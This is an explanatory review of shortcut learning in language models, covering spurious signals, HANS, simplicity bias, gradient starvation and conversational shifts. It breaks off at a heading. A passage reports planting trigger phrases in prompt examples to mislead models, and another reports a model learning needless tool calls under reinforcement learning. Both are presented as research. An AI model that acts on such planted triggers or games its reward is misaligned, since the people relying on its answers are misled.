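# Shortcut learning in large language models when conversational text changes

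## What is a shortcut, and when is a signal in text spurious?

Shortcut learning happens when a machine learning model solves a task with a rule that works on its training data but fails once the data change. In a language model, the rule often relies on a word, tone or layout that happened to occur with the right answer during training. For example, a model that sorts customer messages by urgency might learn that polite messages can wait. Researchers also discuss the problem as "spurious correlation", "dataset bias" or the "Clever Hans effect". It is hard to notice because a model that uses a shortcut can perform as well as or better than one that doesn't, as long as new text resembles the training text.

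Clinicians write a short social history for each patient, covering things like drinking, smoking and drug use, and hospitals want software that turns this text into data. In *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave de-identified notes to several large language models and asked whether each patient's drug use was current, past, or absent or unknown. They then measured the false positive rate, which is how often a model reported drug use for patients with none on record. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, made this error in 66.21% of notes that recorded drinking and 28.83% of notes that did not. For smoking, the figures were 61.11% and 29.76%. When a patient both drank and smoked, the rate was 73.26%.

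A gap like that does not show that the word "alcohol" causes the errors, since notes about drinkers may differ from other notes in many ways. So Sakib and colleagues deleted the mentions of alcohol and ran the model again. The error rate on drinkers' notes fell from 66.21% to 55.17%, so the mentions caused about eleven percentage points of the errors. But with alcohol deleted everywhere, the rate on drinkers' notes was still about twice the 25.23% on the rest, so something else in those notes must account for the remaining difference. It could be the mentions of smoking, because the experiment never removed both at once. Fine-tuning a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, on notes of this kind cut its error rate on drinkers' notes from 73.10% to 32.41%, still well above the 12.16% on the others. Sakib and colleagues suspect that the association comes from the text on which the models first trained,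 but they did not examine that text.

Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic for German audiences in the early 1900s, tapping out answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was watching the questioner, whose posture and face changed at the correct tap. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not. Pfungst had to change the conditions to find this out, because the arithmetic would have kept looking genuine in ordinary performances.

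Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, turned the same idea into a definition. Of all the decision rules a model could implement, or ways of getting from an input to an output, only some fit the training examples. Fewer also fit new examples from the same source, and fewer still keep working on examples from a different source. A shortcut is a rule that succeeds on new examples from the same source but fails on examples from a different one. As a toy demonstration, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network classified new pictures with that arrangement very well but fell to guessing when the shapes moved, because it had learned their location. Shape, location and even the number of white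 pixels all fit the training pictures, so no test on similar pictures could have told the three rules apart.

Which rule is right depends on what people want from the model, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey from Darmstadt, makes this explicit. Its running example is a model that sorts photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. The lake in the background is irrelevant if the task is to judge by the bird's own traits, however well it predicts the label, but if the task is to judge by habitat, the lake is relevant and the plumage is a distraction.

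The survey also distinguishes spurious signals in data from a model's reliance on them. A **spurious signal** is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no bearing on the task. A **core feature** determines the right answer, even when the data change. Both can exist in a dataset that no model has been trained on, whereas a **shortcut** exists only when a model relies on a spurious signal. Confusion between spurious signals and shortcuts is common in the literature on conversation. Finding a spurious signal in a dataset does not show that a model uses it. A model's answer may also change with wording that predicted nothing in training.

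### How a language model turns text into a prediction

Most language models today are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer first splits text into **tokens**, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. A stack of **layers** then revises these lists in order. Inside each layer, **attention heads** move information between token positions. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give the other positions it can access, then adds in a weighted mix of their information. Another component then transforms the list at each position separately. The numbers at a given layer and position are the model's **activations**. After the last layer, the model converts them into a score for each possible output: each token in its vocabulary if it generates text, or each label if it classifies text.

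In the message "Please send someone, water is coming through the ceiling," one attention head might carry information from "water" to the position where the model forms its answer, and another might carry information from "please". Both arrive as numbers in the same list, and nothing in the architecture marks which word is evidence and which is only politeness. How much each affects the answer depends on the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. The model processes a conversation the same way, as one long sequence, with extra markers to show where each **turn**, one speaker's uninterrupted contribution, begins.

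Language models are usually trained in stages. In **pretraining**, the model predicts missing or upcoming tokens across a very large body of text. **Fine-tuning** continues the training on a narrower set of examples, such as labeled messages. Developers then usually test the model on examples they held back from the same collection. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) gives the assumption behind such a test as P_train(X, Y) = P_test(X, Y), where X is the text and Y is the label. This means that every combination of text and label is as likely in the test as in training. A **distribution shift** is any departure from this equality.

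Only some distribution shifts break a shortcut. Honda, Oka and colleagues (2024), in *Not Eliminate but Aggregate*, call a correlation spurious when a feature predicts the label in the training data but that link changes under a relevant shift. If a plumbing firm starts to receive more messages about boilers, the distribution has shifted, but a rule about politeness will work as well as before unless boiler customers differ from the others in how politely they write.

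### Sentence pairs and the first evidence

Much of the early evidence on language came from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or leaves it open. To build the large datasets, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that workers tended to negate something to produce a contradiction, add a purpose or a cause to produce an open case, and drop details to produce an implication. A simple word-based classifier picked the right label for 67.0% of one dataset, SNLI, without seeing the premise, which the task requires. Always guessing the most common label gives 34.3%. On a second dataset, MultiNLI, the classifier scored about 53%, against 35% for guessing. These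 "annotation artifacts" were spurious signals in the data. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested whether models rely on such signals. They suspected that models assume an implication whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise, and found 2,158 training examples in MultiNLI that supported this rule and 261 that contradicted it. Their test set, HANS, includes pairs on which the rule and two narrower versions of it give the wrong answer, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". BERT, then a leading model, scored 84% on MultiNLI. On HANS, it was right in at least 95% of cases where the rules gave the correct answer, but in only 16%, 4% and 16% of cases where the three rules gave the wrong one. Chance was 50%.

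HANS is persuasive because it pairs an imbalance in the training data with failures in the direction that the imbalance predicts. Difficulty alone does not explain the pattern. Crowd workers found the HANS sentences harder than MultiNLI's, but their accuracy was nearly the same whether the right answer was "implied" (75%) or "not implied" (77%). When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, BERT's score on all the HANS categories rose to 100%, so the model had been able to represent the distinction.

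The size of the failure is less certain. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, tested a stronger model, RoBERTa-large, on the misleading pairs in HANS and on ordinary MultiNLI pairs with the same high word overlap and the same kind of answer. It scored 56.2% on the first and 93.6% on the second. HANS leans on passives and on adverbs such as "probably", which are rare in MultiNLI, so a low score there mixes reliance on overlap with plain unfamiliarity. (BERT and RoBERTa date from 2018 and 2019, and none of these scores describes a current system.)

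### Two accounts of "spurious"

Negation shows why "spurious" should be used more carefully. In SNLI, a "not" in the hypothesis predicts a contradiction because of the habits of the workers who wrote the hypotheses. But "not" can also make one sentence contradict another, so a model that ignored it would do poorly at the task.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) give a strict definition of spurious correlation in *Competency Problems*. They argue that no single feature in a language understanding task should carry information about the label by itself, because meaning comes from how words combine. If there are two equally common labels, the probability of either label given any one word should be exactly one half. They call tasks that meet this condition competency problems, and they count any departure from one half as a spurious correlation. Their main example is "amazing" in a film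 review. The word is associated with positive reviews, but a competent reader would not decide on that word alone, because it can also appear in "not amazing", in sarcasm and in "amazing how bad it was".

They also model how such correlations get into a dataset. For example, a balanced pool of complaints might have equal numbers of urgent and non-urgent messages containing "please". If the collection process loses each polite urgent message with probability r but keeps every polite non-urgent one, non-urgent messages make up 1/(2 − r) of the polite messages that remain. This share is one half when r = 0 and 90% when r = 8/9, as would happen if eight out of nine polite people with an urgent problem phoned instead of writing. Collecting more messages in the same way doesn't remove the correlation, because the share converges to 90%.

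Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies by distinguishing two properties. A feature is informative if knowing it changes the odds of the label. The label is invariant to the feature if it would stay the same when someone changed the feature and left the rest of the text alone. Counting examples in a dataset can show whether a feature is informative, but it can't show whether the label is invariant to it, because invariance is a claim about cause and effect.

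A toy grammar shows that a word's correlation with sentiment can differ from its effect on sentiment. Every sentence in the grammar has a topic, a linking verb that may be negated, and an adjective, as in "the pizza was amazing", and only the verb and the adjective determine the sentiment. A parameter α controls how often sentences about pizza are positive. If the topic word always identifies the topic, the share of positive pizza sentences is (1 + α)/2, or 90% at α = 0.8. "Pizza" is then highly informative about sentiment, but replacing it with "sushi" would not change the sentiment of any sentence. If reviewers instead write "was great", "was awful", "wasn't great" and "wasn't awful" equally often, "great" appears in as many negative sentences as positive ones. It is then uninformative by itself, although changing it to "awful" would flip the sentiment of every sentence in which it occurs.

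Replacing "amazing" with "dreadful" in a short film review usually changes the right label. Gardner and colleagues count the correlation between "amazing" and the label as spurious because the word is informative. Eisenstein, on the causal reading, does not, because changing the word can change the label. Deleting "please" from the message about the ceiling doesn't stop the leak, so the right label stays the same. If "please" nonetheless predicts "not urgent" in the training data, that correlation is spurious on both accounts.

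The disagreement over "amazing" is partly about purpose. Gardner and colleagues want to test whether a machine understands language, and a test that can be solved from a single word is a poor way to do that. They concede that using the word helps if the only goal is to classify film reviews accurately. Eisenstein is asking which correlations are likely to fail elsewhere. Some reviewers might well dislike pizza, but it is hard to imagine any using "amazing" as an insult. He also shows that the strict condition is demanding, since even in his three-part grammar it holds only when several probabilities balance perfectly, and in real language far more would have to balance. For conversation, the invariance test seems more useful, because nearly every word in a real dataset is informative to some degree, and a criterion that flags them all gives little help in deciding which to worry about. However,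 applying the invariance test requires someone who knows the task well enough to say what would happen if the feature changed.

Joshi and colleagues use this difference to determine how a model should treat a word. They ask how likely replacing the word is to change the label (necessity), and how likely adding it is to produce the label where the label was absent (sufficiency). "Please" is low on both, so a good model's answer should not depend on it at all. "Not" is high on necessity and low on sufficiency, so a good model has to use it together with its context. When the researchers removed information about negation from a model's internal representations, performance dropped markedly, as one would expect if the model needed it.

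Even "please" is not a clear-cut case. The argument above assumes that the text causes the label, because someone reads the message and decides how urgent it is. Causation can also run the other way, as Eisenstein notes for labels in general. Someone with a flooded kitchen might leave out "please" because the problem is urgent and they are in a hurry. The missing "please" can then help a model detect urgency, but how well depends on who is writing and through what channel.

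A correlation can also last without being causal. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which vary together because both follow the phase of the moon. Changing the tide would not brighten the night, so statisticians call the correlation spurious, but it is stable enough to use for prediction for centuries. Politeness has no such stable common cause linking it to what a model predicts. Eisenstein argues that an expression's frequency changes between settings far more readily than its meaning, which is a good reason to distrust "please" as a signal even where it has worked so far.

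### The "please" example in numbers

Suppose a company trains two models to mark complaints as urgent or not urgent, with equal numbers of each. In 90% of the training messages, the label is "not urgent" if the message contains "please" and "urgent" if it doesn't. The content of the message, apart from "please", gives the right label in 80% of cases, since some complaints are vague. The first model uses only whether "please" appears, and the second uses only the content. Assume that the content stays equally reliable when the customers' manners change.

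| Messages in which "please" matches the label | Accuracy, cue only | Accuracy, content only |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (training) | 90% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 10% | 10% | 80% |

The match would fall to 50% if the company introduced a web form that put "please" at the top of every message, and the cue-only model would then do no better than a coin flip. The match could fall to 10% on an emergency line where frightened people write "please, please hurry" and routine requests arrive as curt automated tickets. The cue-only model would then do much worse than a coin flip, because it would still apply the old rule. The content-only model is more accurate whenever the match is below 80%. But a company that tested both models on held-back training messages would see 90% accuracy for the cue-only model and 80% for the content-only model, and would choose the first. Training that rewards only accuracy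 also tends to favor the cue.

A model can take in everything the customer wrote and still rely on a shortcut. If the cue's errors are independent of the content's errors, the training data support odds of 9 to 1 for the label the cue indicates and 4 to 1 for the label the content indicates. When the two disagree, the odds favor the cue's label by 9 to 4. A model that weighs the evidence perfectly for its training data will therefore give the same label as the cue-only model on every message, and its accuracy will also fall to 50% and 10%. The content affects only the model's confidence, which is about 97% when the two sources agree and 69% when they conflict.

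The cue-only model's errors are visible before any shift. Out of 1,000 training messages, 100 break the pattern because they are polite and urgent or curt and not urgent, and the model gets all of them wrong. Its **worst-group accuracy**, meaning its accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst, is therefore 0%. The content-only model scores 80% in every group if its mistakes are unrelated to politeness. Comparing accuracy across groups also gives better evidence of a shortcut than a drop in average accuracy does. If the new messages were vaguer as well as differently polite, the content-only model would lose accuracy too, much as unfamiliar grammar may have lowered scores on HANS. Errors concentrated where the cue and the label disagree are much harder to explain without the shortcut, provided those messages are otherwise no harder to read.

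## Why do transformer language models learn shortcuts?

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower its average loss, a penalty that grows as the model puts less probability on the right answer. The model can lower this average by using any feature that predicts the answer, whether the feature determines the answer or only tends to occur with it. Rare exceptions, such as the polite but urgent messages in the "please" example, add little to the average.

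This explains why a cue is worth learning, but not why a model would learn it instead of another feature. In the training pictures of stars and moons, shape and location predicted the label equally well, but the network learned location. In other experiments, networks relied on a cue even though another feature in the same data predicted the label better. Average loss alone would favor the better predictor, so the explanation must also involve how networks learn.

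### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties of a feature. **Predictivity** is how often the feature indicates the correct label in the training data. **Availability** is how easily a network can extract the feature from its input. "Please" is probably more available than urgency, because a model can detect it from a single token, while recognizing that a burst pipe is urgent may take several words and some knowledge of plumbing.

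The researchers built artificial datasets so they could vary how available a shortcut was separately from how well it predicted the label. Each input was a list of 100 numbers encoding a core feature and a shortcut feature. The core feature matched the label 90% of the time, and the shortcut feature matched it at most that often. Multiplying the shortcut's contribution to the input made it more available without changing how well it predicted the label. Even the statistically best classifier uses a shortcut to some extent when the two features are correlated, so the researchers measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than that classifier did. This "shortcut bias" ranges from −1 to 1, and zero means no excess reliance.

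When both features were 90% predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. When that feature's availability was amplified enough, they relied more on it even if it was less predictive, and in one example the bias toward it was 0.53. The bias was larger in deeper networks, and larger in networks with nonlinear units than in purely linear ones. Hermann and colleagues derived that a simplified two-layer network with a common nonlinearity (ReLU) is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product *aμ*, where *a* is the feature's availability and *μ* is how far apart it places the two classes. The derivation assumes a very wide network and tightly clustered data.

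These experiments used simple feedforward networks and image classifiers. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) ran related tests on small transformers, with strings of bits as input. Each feature was a parity, which is whether a hidden half of the string contained an odd number of ones. A longer string makes a parity harder to learn, and random errors in the labels make it less predictive. One dataset had five easy features that matched the label 60% of the time and one harder feature that always matched it. With 8,000 examples, a transformer and a feedforward network both fitted the training data almost perfectly, but in most cases they struggled to use the harder feature once its string reached ten bits. When they were trained on fresh examples at every step, the feedforward network improved and the transformer often got worse.

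Overall, Paren's transformers handled noisy features better than the feedforward networks did, and hard features worse. The transformers also had about 35 times as many parameters, so architecture is not the only difference. In an easier dataset with only two features, both kinds of network used the better one once they had 80,000 examples, with the transformer's training time extended to match.

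### Simplicity bias

One explanation for differences in availability is **simplicity bias**, the tendency of networks to learn simple rules before, or instead of, complicated ones. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports an extreme case. Its experiments trained feedforward, convolutional and recurrent networks on synthetic data and images in which a simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. Scrambling the simple feature reduced accuracy to chance, while scrambling the complex ones left it perfect, so the networks had made essentially no use of the complex features.

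"Simple" has no agreed definition. Paren lists several, including how few straight pieces the decision boundary needs and how easily one can read the feature from an untrained network. "Feature" is also hard to define. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that this is why earlier demonstrations relied on partly artificial image datasets.

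Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compressing the labels. The best rule is the one that minimizes its own length plus the length of the corrections it needs. Suppose a cue is right 90% of the time and a longer rule is right 99% of the time. Corrections take about 0.47 bits per message for the cue and 0.08 for the longer rule. If the longer rule takes 1,000 extra bits to describe, it has the shorter total after roughly 2,600 messages. More data should therefore move a network from shortcuts to complex features, and Marty and colleagues found this shift on a partly synthetic benchmark. But the extra data helps only if the complex feature predicts better. In the "please" example, the cue predicts better than the content, so more messages of the same kind would never give a content-only rule the shorter total.

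*Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training, cites evidence that language models' predictions track the frequencies of single words very early in training, and that the models soon develop a component for predicting a word from the one before it. It also warns that the bias toward simple patterns may come from the data, because networks may learn the most frequent patterns first and those may happen to be simple.

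A model that learns a simple pattern first may not rely on it in the end. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) argues that a low loss on a text implies that the model used the easiest available feature, such as a stock phrase or a stylistic cue. That doesn't follow, because a model that used the core feature would also have a low loss.

### Gradient starvation

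*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term **gradient starvation** for when learning one feature slows the learning of another. The gradient determines how training changes each weight. With cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, each example contributes to the gradient in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the right label, so examples the model already gets right with confidence contribute almost nothing.

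The "please" example shows the effect in numbers:

1. At the start, the model gives each label a probability of 50%, so every message contributes with a strength of 0.5. The content agrees with the label in 80% of messages and disagrees in 20%, so the net push toward using the content is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.30.
2. The model learns the cue first. On the 90% of messages where the cue is right, *p* rises to 0.9 and the strength falls to 0.1. On the other 10%, the strength rises to 0.9. The average is now 0.18.
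3. The push toward the content has therefore fallen to 0.18 × 0.6 = 0.108, about a third of what it was.

If the cue were right 99% of the time, the push would fall to about 0.012. The model could still learn the content, but much more slowly. Meanwhile, a large network can reduce its loss on the exceptions by memorizing them.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates this with points on a plane. When a tiny shift in the points let a straight line separate the two classes, the network used only the horizontal axis. Longer training, a different optimizer and several standard remedies for overfitting did not change this. The paper also proves that increasing the strength of the stronger feature, *s*₁, reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one, *z*₂ (formally, d*z*₂/d(*s*₁²) < 0). The proof covers very wide networks, two classes and two features whose learning is linked.

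Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) provide a partial check on text in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*. They trained a classifier to detect toxic online comments and tracked the gradient from each group of examples. The gradient from the majority group, where the spurious signal agreed with the label, soon vanished. The gradient from the minority group started high and then decayed too. This matches the account above, but it doesn't show that the classifier would have learned the core feature if the gradient had lasted.

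### Shortcuts as top eigenfunctions

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) ask in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* whether a shortcut keeps its advantage once training is complete. They use the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how much a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. The kernel's eigenfunctions are patterns of output across the data, and each has an eigenvalue that sets how fast the network learns it. For a very wide network trained on squared error, the unlearned share of a pattern after time *t* is e^(−*ηλt*), where *λ* is the eigenvalue and *η* the learning rate. If a cue's eigenvalue is ten times that of the content, the network still has 63% of the content pattern to learn when it has 1% of the cue pattern left.

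The analysis models the training data as clusters, most of which share the spurious signal. It shows that, for clusters with centers of similar size, those holding more of the data correspond to larger eigenvalues, so the network learns the shortcut first. Lim and colleagues then calculate how much weight each pattern has after training. If the cluster centers are at right angles to one another, the size of the weight is

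*w* = *πm* / (*V* + *πm*²),

where *π* is the cluster's share of the data, *m* is the distance of its center from zero, and *V* is the average variance within clusters. With *m* = 1 and *V* = 0.1, a cluster with 90% of the data has a weight of 0.9 and one with 10% has a weight of 0.5. With *V* = 0, both weights would be 1. The shortcut's lasting advantage therefore depends on the examples within each cluster varying.

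Earlier work attributed much of shortcut learning to cross-entropy's tendency to maximize the margin, the gap between the decision boundary and the nearest examples. *Gradient Starvation* proposes limiting the margin by penalizing large outputs. Lim and colleagues show that, as this penalty grows, the boundary approaches the one squared error would produce, which still favors the shortcut.

Their result is consistent with Hermann and colleagues' finding that linear networks are unbiased, meaning that they don't use an available feature more than the data justify. Lim and colleagues measure something different, which is how much influence a common feature has, as derived from the best linear fit to the data. A linear network can therefore depend heavily on a shortcut without using it more than the data justify, just as the perfect weigher of evidence in the "please" example follows the cue.

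Lim and colleagues proved their results for linear networks and also tested small nonlinear networks and an image classifier, ResNet-18, on photographs of birds and faces. The labels that the shortcut would give aligned better with the top eigenfunctions than the true labels did. This alignment is less surprising because the researchers chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's own predictions. Neither this analysis nor the theorem on gradient starvation covers a transformer trained on text, so both mechanisms are plausible but not established for large language models.

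### Where in training a shortcut can enter

A language model can pick up a shortcut at several points, starting with pretraining. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls tendencies that a model brings to every prompt "instinctive" and those it takes from examples in the prompt "acquired". Its evidence for instinctive tendencies includes GPT-4's performance on ciphers that shift each letter by a fixed number of places. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on the three most common shifts and below 3% on all others. This shows that its performance depends on how often a task occurs in training text, but the low scores could reflect a lack of practice rather than a shortcut.

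Fine-tuning gives clearer cases because researchers can plant the signal themselves. For the Amazon study *Generative vs Discriminative?*, Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite film reviews in two styles without changing their sentiment. In the most skewed version, 90% of positive training reviews were in Gen Z slang and 90% of negative ones were in Shakespearean English. The researchers fine-tuned BERT and tested it on reviews with randomly assigned styles. Accuracy on the worst combination of style and sentiment was about 27%, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

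A model can also learn a shortcut from its prompt, without any change to its weights, through in-context learning, in which it infers a task from a few worked examples. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, added a trigger, such as a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut," to the examples with one label, then put the same trigger into test texts with the other label. When the trigger was a word, GPT-2-large's accuracy on one set of film reviews fell from 63.46% to 22.01%. On another set, the accuracy of OPT-13B, the largest model tested, fell from 96.03% to 75.40% with a word as the trigger and to 62.31% with the sentence. Adding triggers only to the prompt or only to the test texts changed accuracy far less, so the drop depended on the trigger appearing in both. Biblical or Shakespearean style also worked as a trigger, and having the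 trigger in just one of eight examples was enough to lower accuracy.

Larger models usually lost more accuracy, though not on every dataset. The smallest model, GPT-2-base, started at about chance accuracy, so its small losses on some datasets are weak evidence that it resists shortcuts. All these models are several generations old. A prompt with so few examples also leaves the task ambiguous, since the trigger and the sentiment both fit the labels.

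Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, found a related problem in transformers trained to learn from examples. Training does not discourage the model from using a spurious signal if the signal holds in both the examples and the question that follows. Their inputs were numerical representations of images, not text.

In reinforcement learning, a model makes its own attempts at a task, and training reinforces those that earn a reward. When the reward comes from a model of human preferences, that model can have shortcuts of its own. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, to answer 500 factual and 500 mathematical questions using web search and a Python interpreter. In one run, every factual question began with a line imitating a reference to a web index. The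 researchers then added this line to problems from GSM8K, a grade-school math dataset that doesn't require search. The search rate was 40.1% with the line and 0.9% without it. Accuracy barely changed, at 83.0% with the line and 84.4% without, so checking only the final answers would not have revealed the shortcut.

Training on math questions with cues that suggested programming had almost no such effect. When Yang and colleagues put these cues on factual questions, two of the three changed the rate of Python calls by less than one percentage point. The third raised the rate by 5.2 points, but it also raised the rate by 4.1 points in a model that had never trained with the cue.

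Yang and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to task competence, arguing that a model links a cue to a tool only if it has learned to use that tool well. During training, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on the math questions stayed between 45% and 50%. When they swapped the cues, search cues on math questions still produced no shortcut, as the explanation predicts. But programming cues on factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points, so the cue's meaning seems to matter as well.

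The explanation is plausible, since training has little to reinforce if using a tool doesn't increase the reward. But the two tasks differ in more than how well the model learned them, and each condition had only one run of 30 training steps. There is stronger evidence that the reward permitted the shortcut. The 39.2-point gap disappeared when the researchers subtracted 0.5 for each tool call that another model judged unnecessary.

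### Does modeling the whole text help?

Most classifiers are discriminative, meaning they learn the probability of a label given a text. A generative classifier learns the probability of a text given each label, then picks the label under which the text is most probable. Li and colleagues argue that the generative approach should protect against shortcuts. A discriminative model can stop learning once a cue predicts the label, but a generative model's gradient doesn't fade because the model has to account for every word.

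Li and colleagues found that generative classifiers beat discriminative ones under distribution shift on all five benchmarks they tried. Only one of these, CivilComments, was a text benchmark. Its task is to identify toxic comments, and mentions of groups such as Muslims or women can act as spurious signals. The generative model had higher worst-group accuracy there than a standard discriminative one (61.4% against 53.3%) but lower overall accuracy (79.8% against 90.6%). On artificial data, neither approach always won, and the generative one did worse when the core feature was noisy.

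Kasa and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for text. Of two small networks with nearly equal numbers of parameters, the generative one had lower worst-group accuracy on artificial data. In the film-review experiment, worst-group accuracy was nearly zero for a generative GPT-2 and 27% for BERT. On CivilComments, it was 32.8% for a pretrained generative GPT-2 and 44.8% for BERT. The researchers argue that a generative model has to learn the spurious signal too, as part of what texts with a given label look like, so a text that breaks the pattern seems improbable under its true label.

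The smallest generative model tested had 88.6% accuracy overall on CivilComments but 0% on its worst group. A model that gives every comment the more common label would get the same scores. This suggests that the generative model had failed to learn the task, which makes its 0% score weaker evidence of shortcut learning.

Li and colleagues selected their final models for accuracy averaged over the two classes, while Kasa and colleagues used a score that gives more weight to the common class. A model that flags more comments as toxic can do better on toxic comments about minorities and worse overall, so this difference may also explain part of the disagreement.

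Both papers include a third design, a model that learns to predict the text and then the label after it. This resembles how chatbots usually read a text before producing a label. Li and colleagues found that learning to predict the text barely changed worst-group accuracy (35.4% with it, 35.7% without). In the Amazon experiments, this design outperformed BERT at two sizes when trained from scratch, by about 10 and 12 percentage points, but did about 4 points worse when both started from pretrained weights. Learning to predict whole texts, as language models do in pretraining, therefore doesn't reliably prevent shortcuts when the model later has to choose a label.

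## How does conversational text differ between training and use?

Conversation has surface features that edited prose mostly lacks, and any of them can become a spurious signal if it happens to correlate with a label. These features also change easily. People write differently to a chatbot than to a person, and typing, dictation or transcription software can alter their words before a model receives them. The table gives invented examples of how a feature could become linked to a label and how that link could break.

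| Surface feature | How it could come to predict a label | How the link could break |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness | People with routine questions write "please" more often than people with urgent ones | A chatbot replaces the human agents, and customers stop writing "please" |
| Fragments | Returning customers write "still broken", so fragments predict "existing case" | New customers write fragments to the chatbot too |
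| Typing errors | People locked out of their accounts type in a hurry, so errors predict "account access" | Customers start dictating their messages |
| Hesitations | A clinic transcribes patients by hand and healthy volunteers with software that drops "um", so "um" predicts illness | The clinic uses the software for everyone |
| Speaker labels | The complaints team's transcripts say "Caller" and the sales team's say "Customer" | Both teams move to the same system |
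| Turn order | Agents ask for an account number first, so refund requests come late in a chat | The chatbot asks for the reason first |
| Replies that adapt to the other speaker | Experienced agents repeat a customer's words and also solve more problems, so repetition predicts "solved" | The chatbot repeats every customer's words |

These features are sometimes relevant. Zhang and Zhao (2021), in *Advances in Multi-turn Dialogue Comprehension*, point out that speakers leave words out, drift between topics and cannot take back what they have said. They add that the latest turns usually matter most for the reply. A model that ignored turn order would therefore misread many conversations.

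The way a conversation is transcribed can determine whether hesitations appear in the text. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) notes that developers often design speech recognition software to omit them for readability. But people with dementia say "uh" and "um" more often, so these words can help a classifier detect the condition. In *WhisperD*, Akinrintoyo, Abdelhalim and Salomons (2025) tested four sizes of OpenAI's Whisper on recordings of people with dementia and found that the transcripts kept only 4% to 7% of these words. If a clinic switched to Whisper, a classifier trained on careful human transcripts would lose most of this signal, even though patients hesitated as much as before. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) describes a similar problem in medical audio, where researchers often record patients and healthy volunteers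 in different rooms.

The number of turns can be a signal too. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 249,834 conversations with the chatbot Claude, using a language model to rate the stakes of each. Conversations about private, easily reversible tasks averaged 6.5 turns, and those about high-stakes tasks averaged 12.4. A classifier could learn to estimate the stakes partly by counting turns, and it would underestimate them if a new version of the chatbot asked fewer questions and so made conversations shorter.

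*Mind your manners* (Lazebnik, Zalmanson and Mokryn, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,684 participants became less polite to an AI system as they worked with it. Their politeness recovered briefly at the start of a second task. Participants stayed polite for longer when the system had a human-like picture.

### Two kinds of shift

A feature A can become more or less common while its relation to the label Y stays the same, so P(A) changes but P(Y | A) does not. A shift can also change the relation itself, P(Y | A). Counting how often the feature occurs may not distinguish the two kinds of shift.

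Take the earlier example, in which 500 of 1,000 training messages contain "please" and 90% of those are not urgent, while 90% of the other 500 are urgent. There are two ways the number of polite messages could fall to 250:

- **Half of the polite customers stop writing.** The remaining polite messages are still 90% non-urgent, and the curt ones are still 90% urgent. The cue-only model is right on 675 of the 750 messages, which is 90%, as before.
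- **Half of the polite customers keep writing but drop "please".** The curt messages now include 225 more that are not urgent, so only 63% of them are urgent. The cue-only model is right on 700 of the 1,000 messages, or 70%.

The content-only model scores 80% either way, because it gives the same answer with or without "please" and the relationship between content and label has not changed. The second kind of shift therefore harms only a model that relies on the feature. A general decline in politeness is enough to cause this shift, even if nobody reverses their habits.

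The first kind can lower the accuracy of a model that uses no shortcut if the text is unfamiliar, as with the passives in HANS. In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) gave five open models questions in math, science, coding and general knowledge, then changed the questions' form. Typing errors reduced accuracy by 3.0% on average, in relative terms, and versions that imitated speech or dictation software reduced it by 9.7%. Misspelling a math problem doesn't change its answer, and there is no obvious reason why misspellings would have predicted particular answers in training. The losses instead tended to be larger when fewer of the question's original tokens survived the change (a correlation of 0.79).

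Typing errors also reduced accuracy the most in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), which tested whether models could identify what a user wanted. Converting text to lower case had no measurable effect on the 28 more accurate models, and removing punctuation had almost none. The most accurate model on clean text, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, lost nearly nine times as much accuracy to typing errors as its successor, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A drop in accuracy on messier messages is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut.

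### Messages to people and to chatbots

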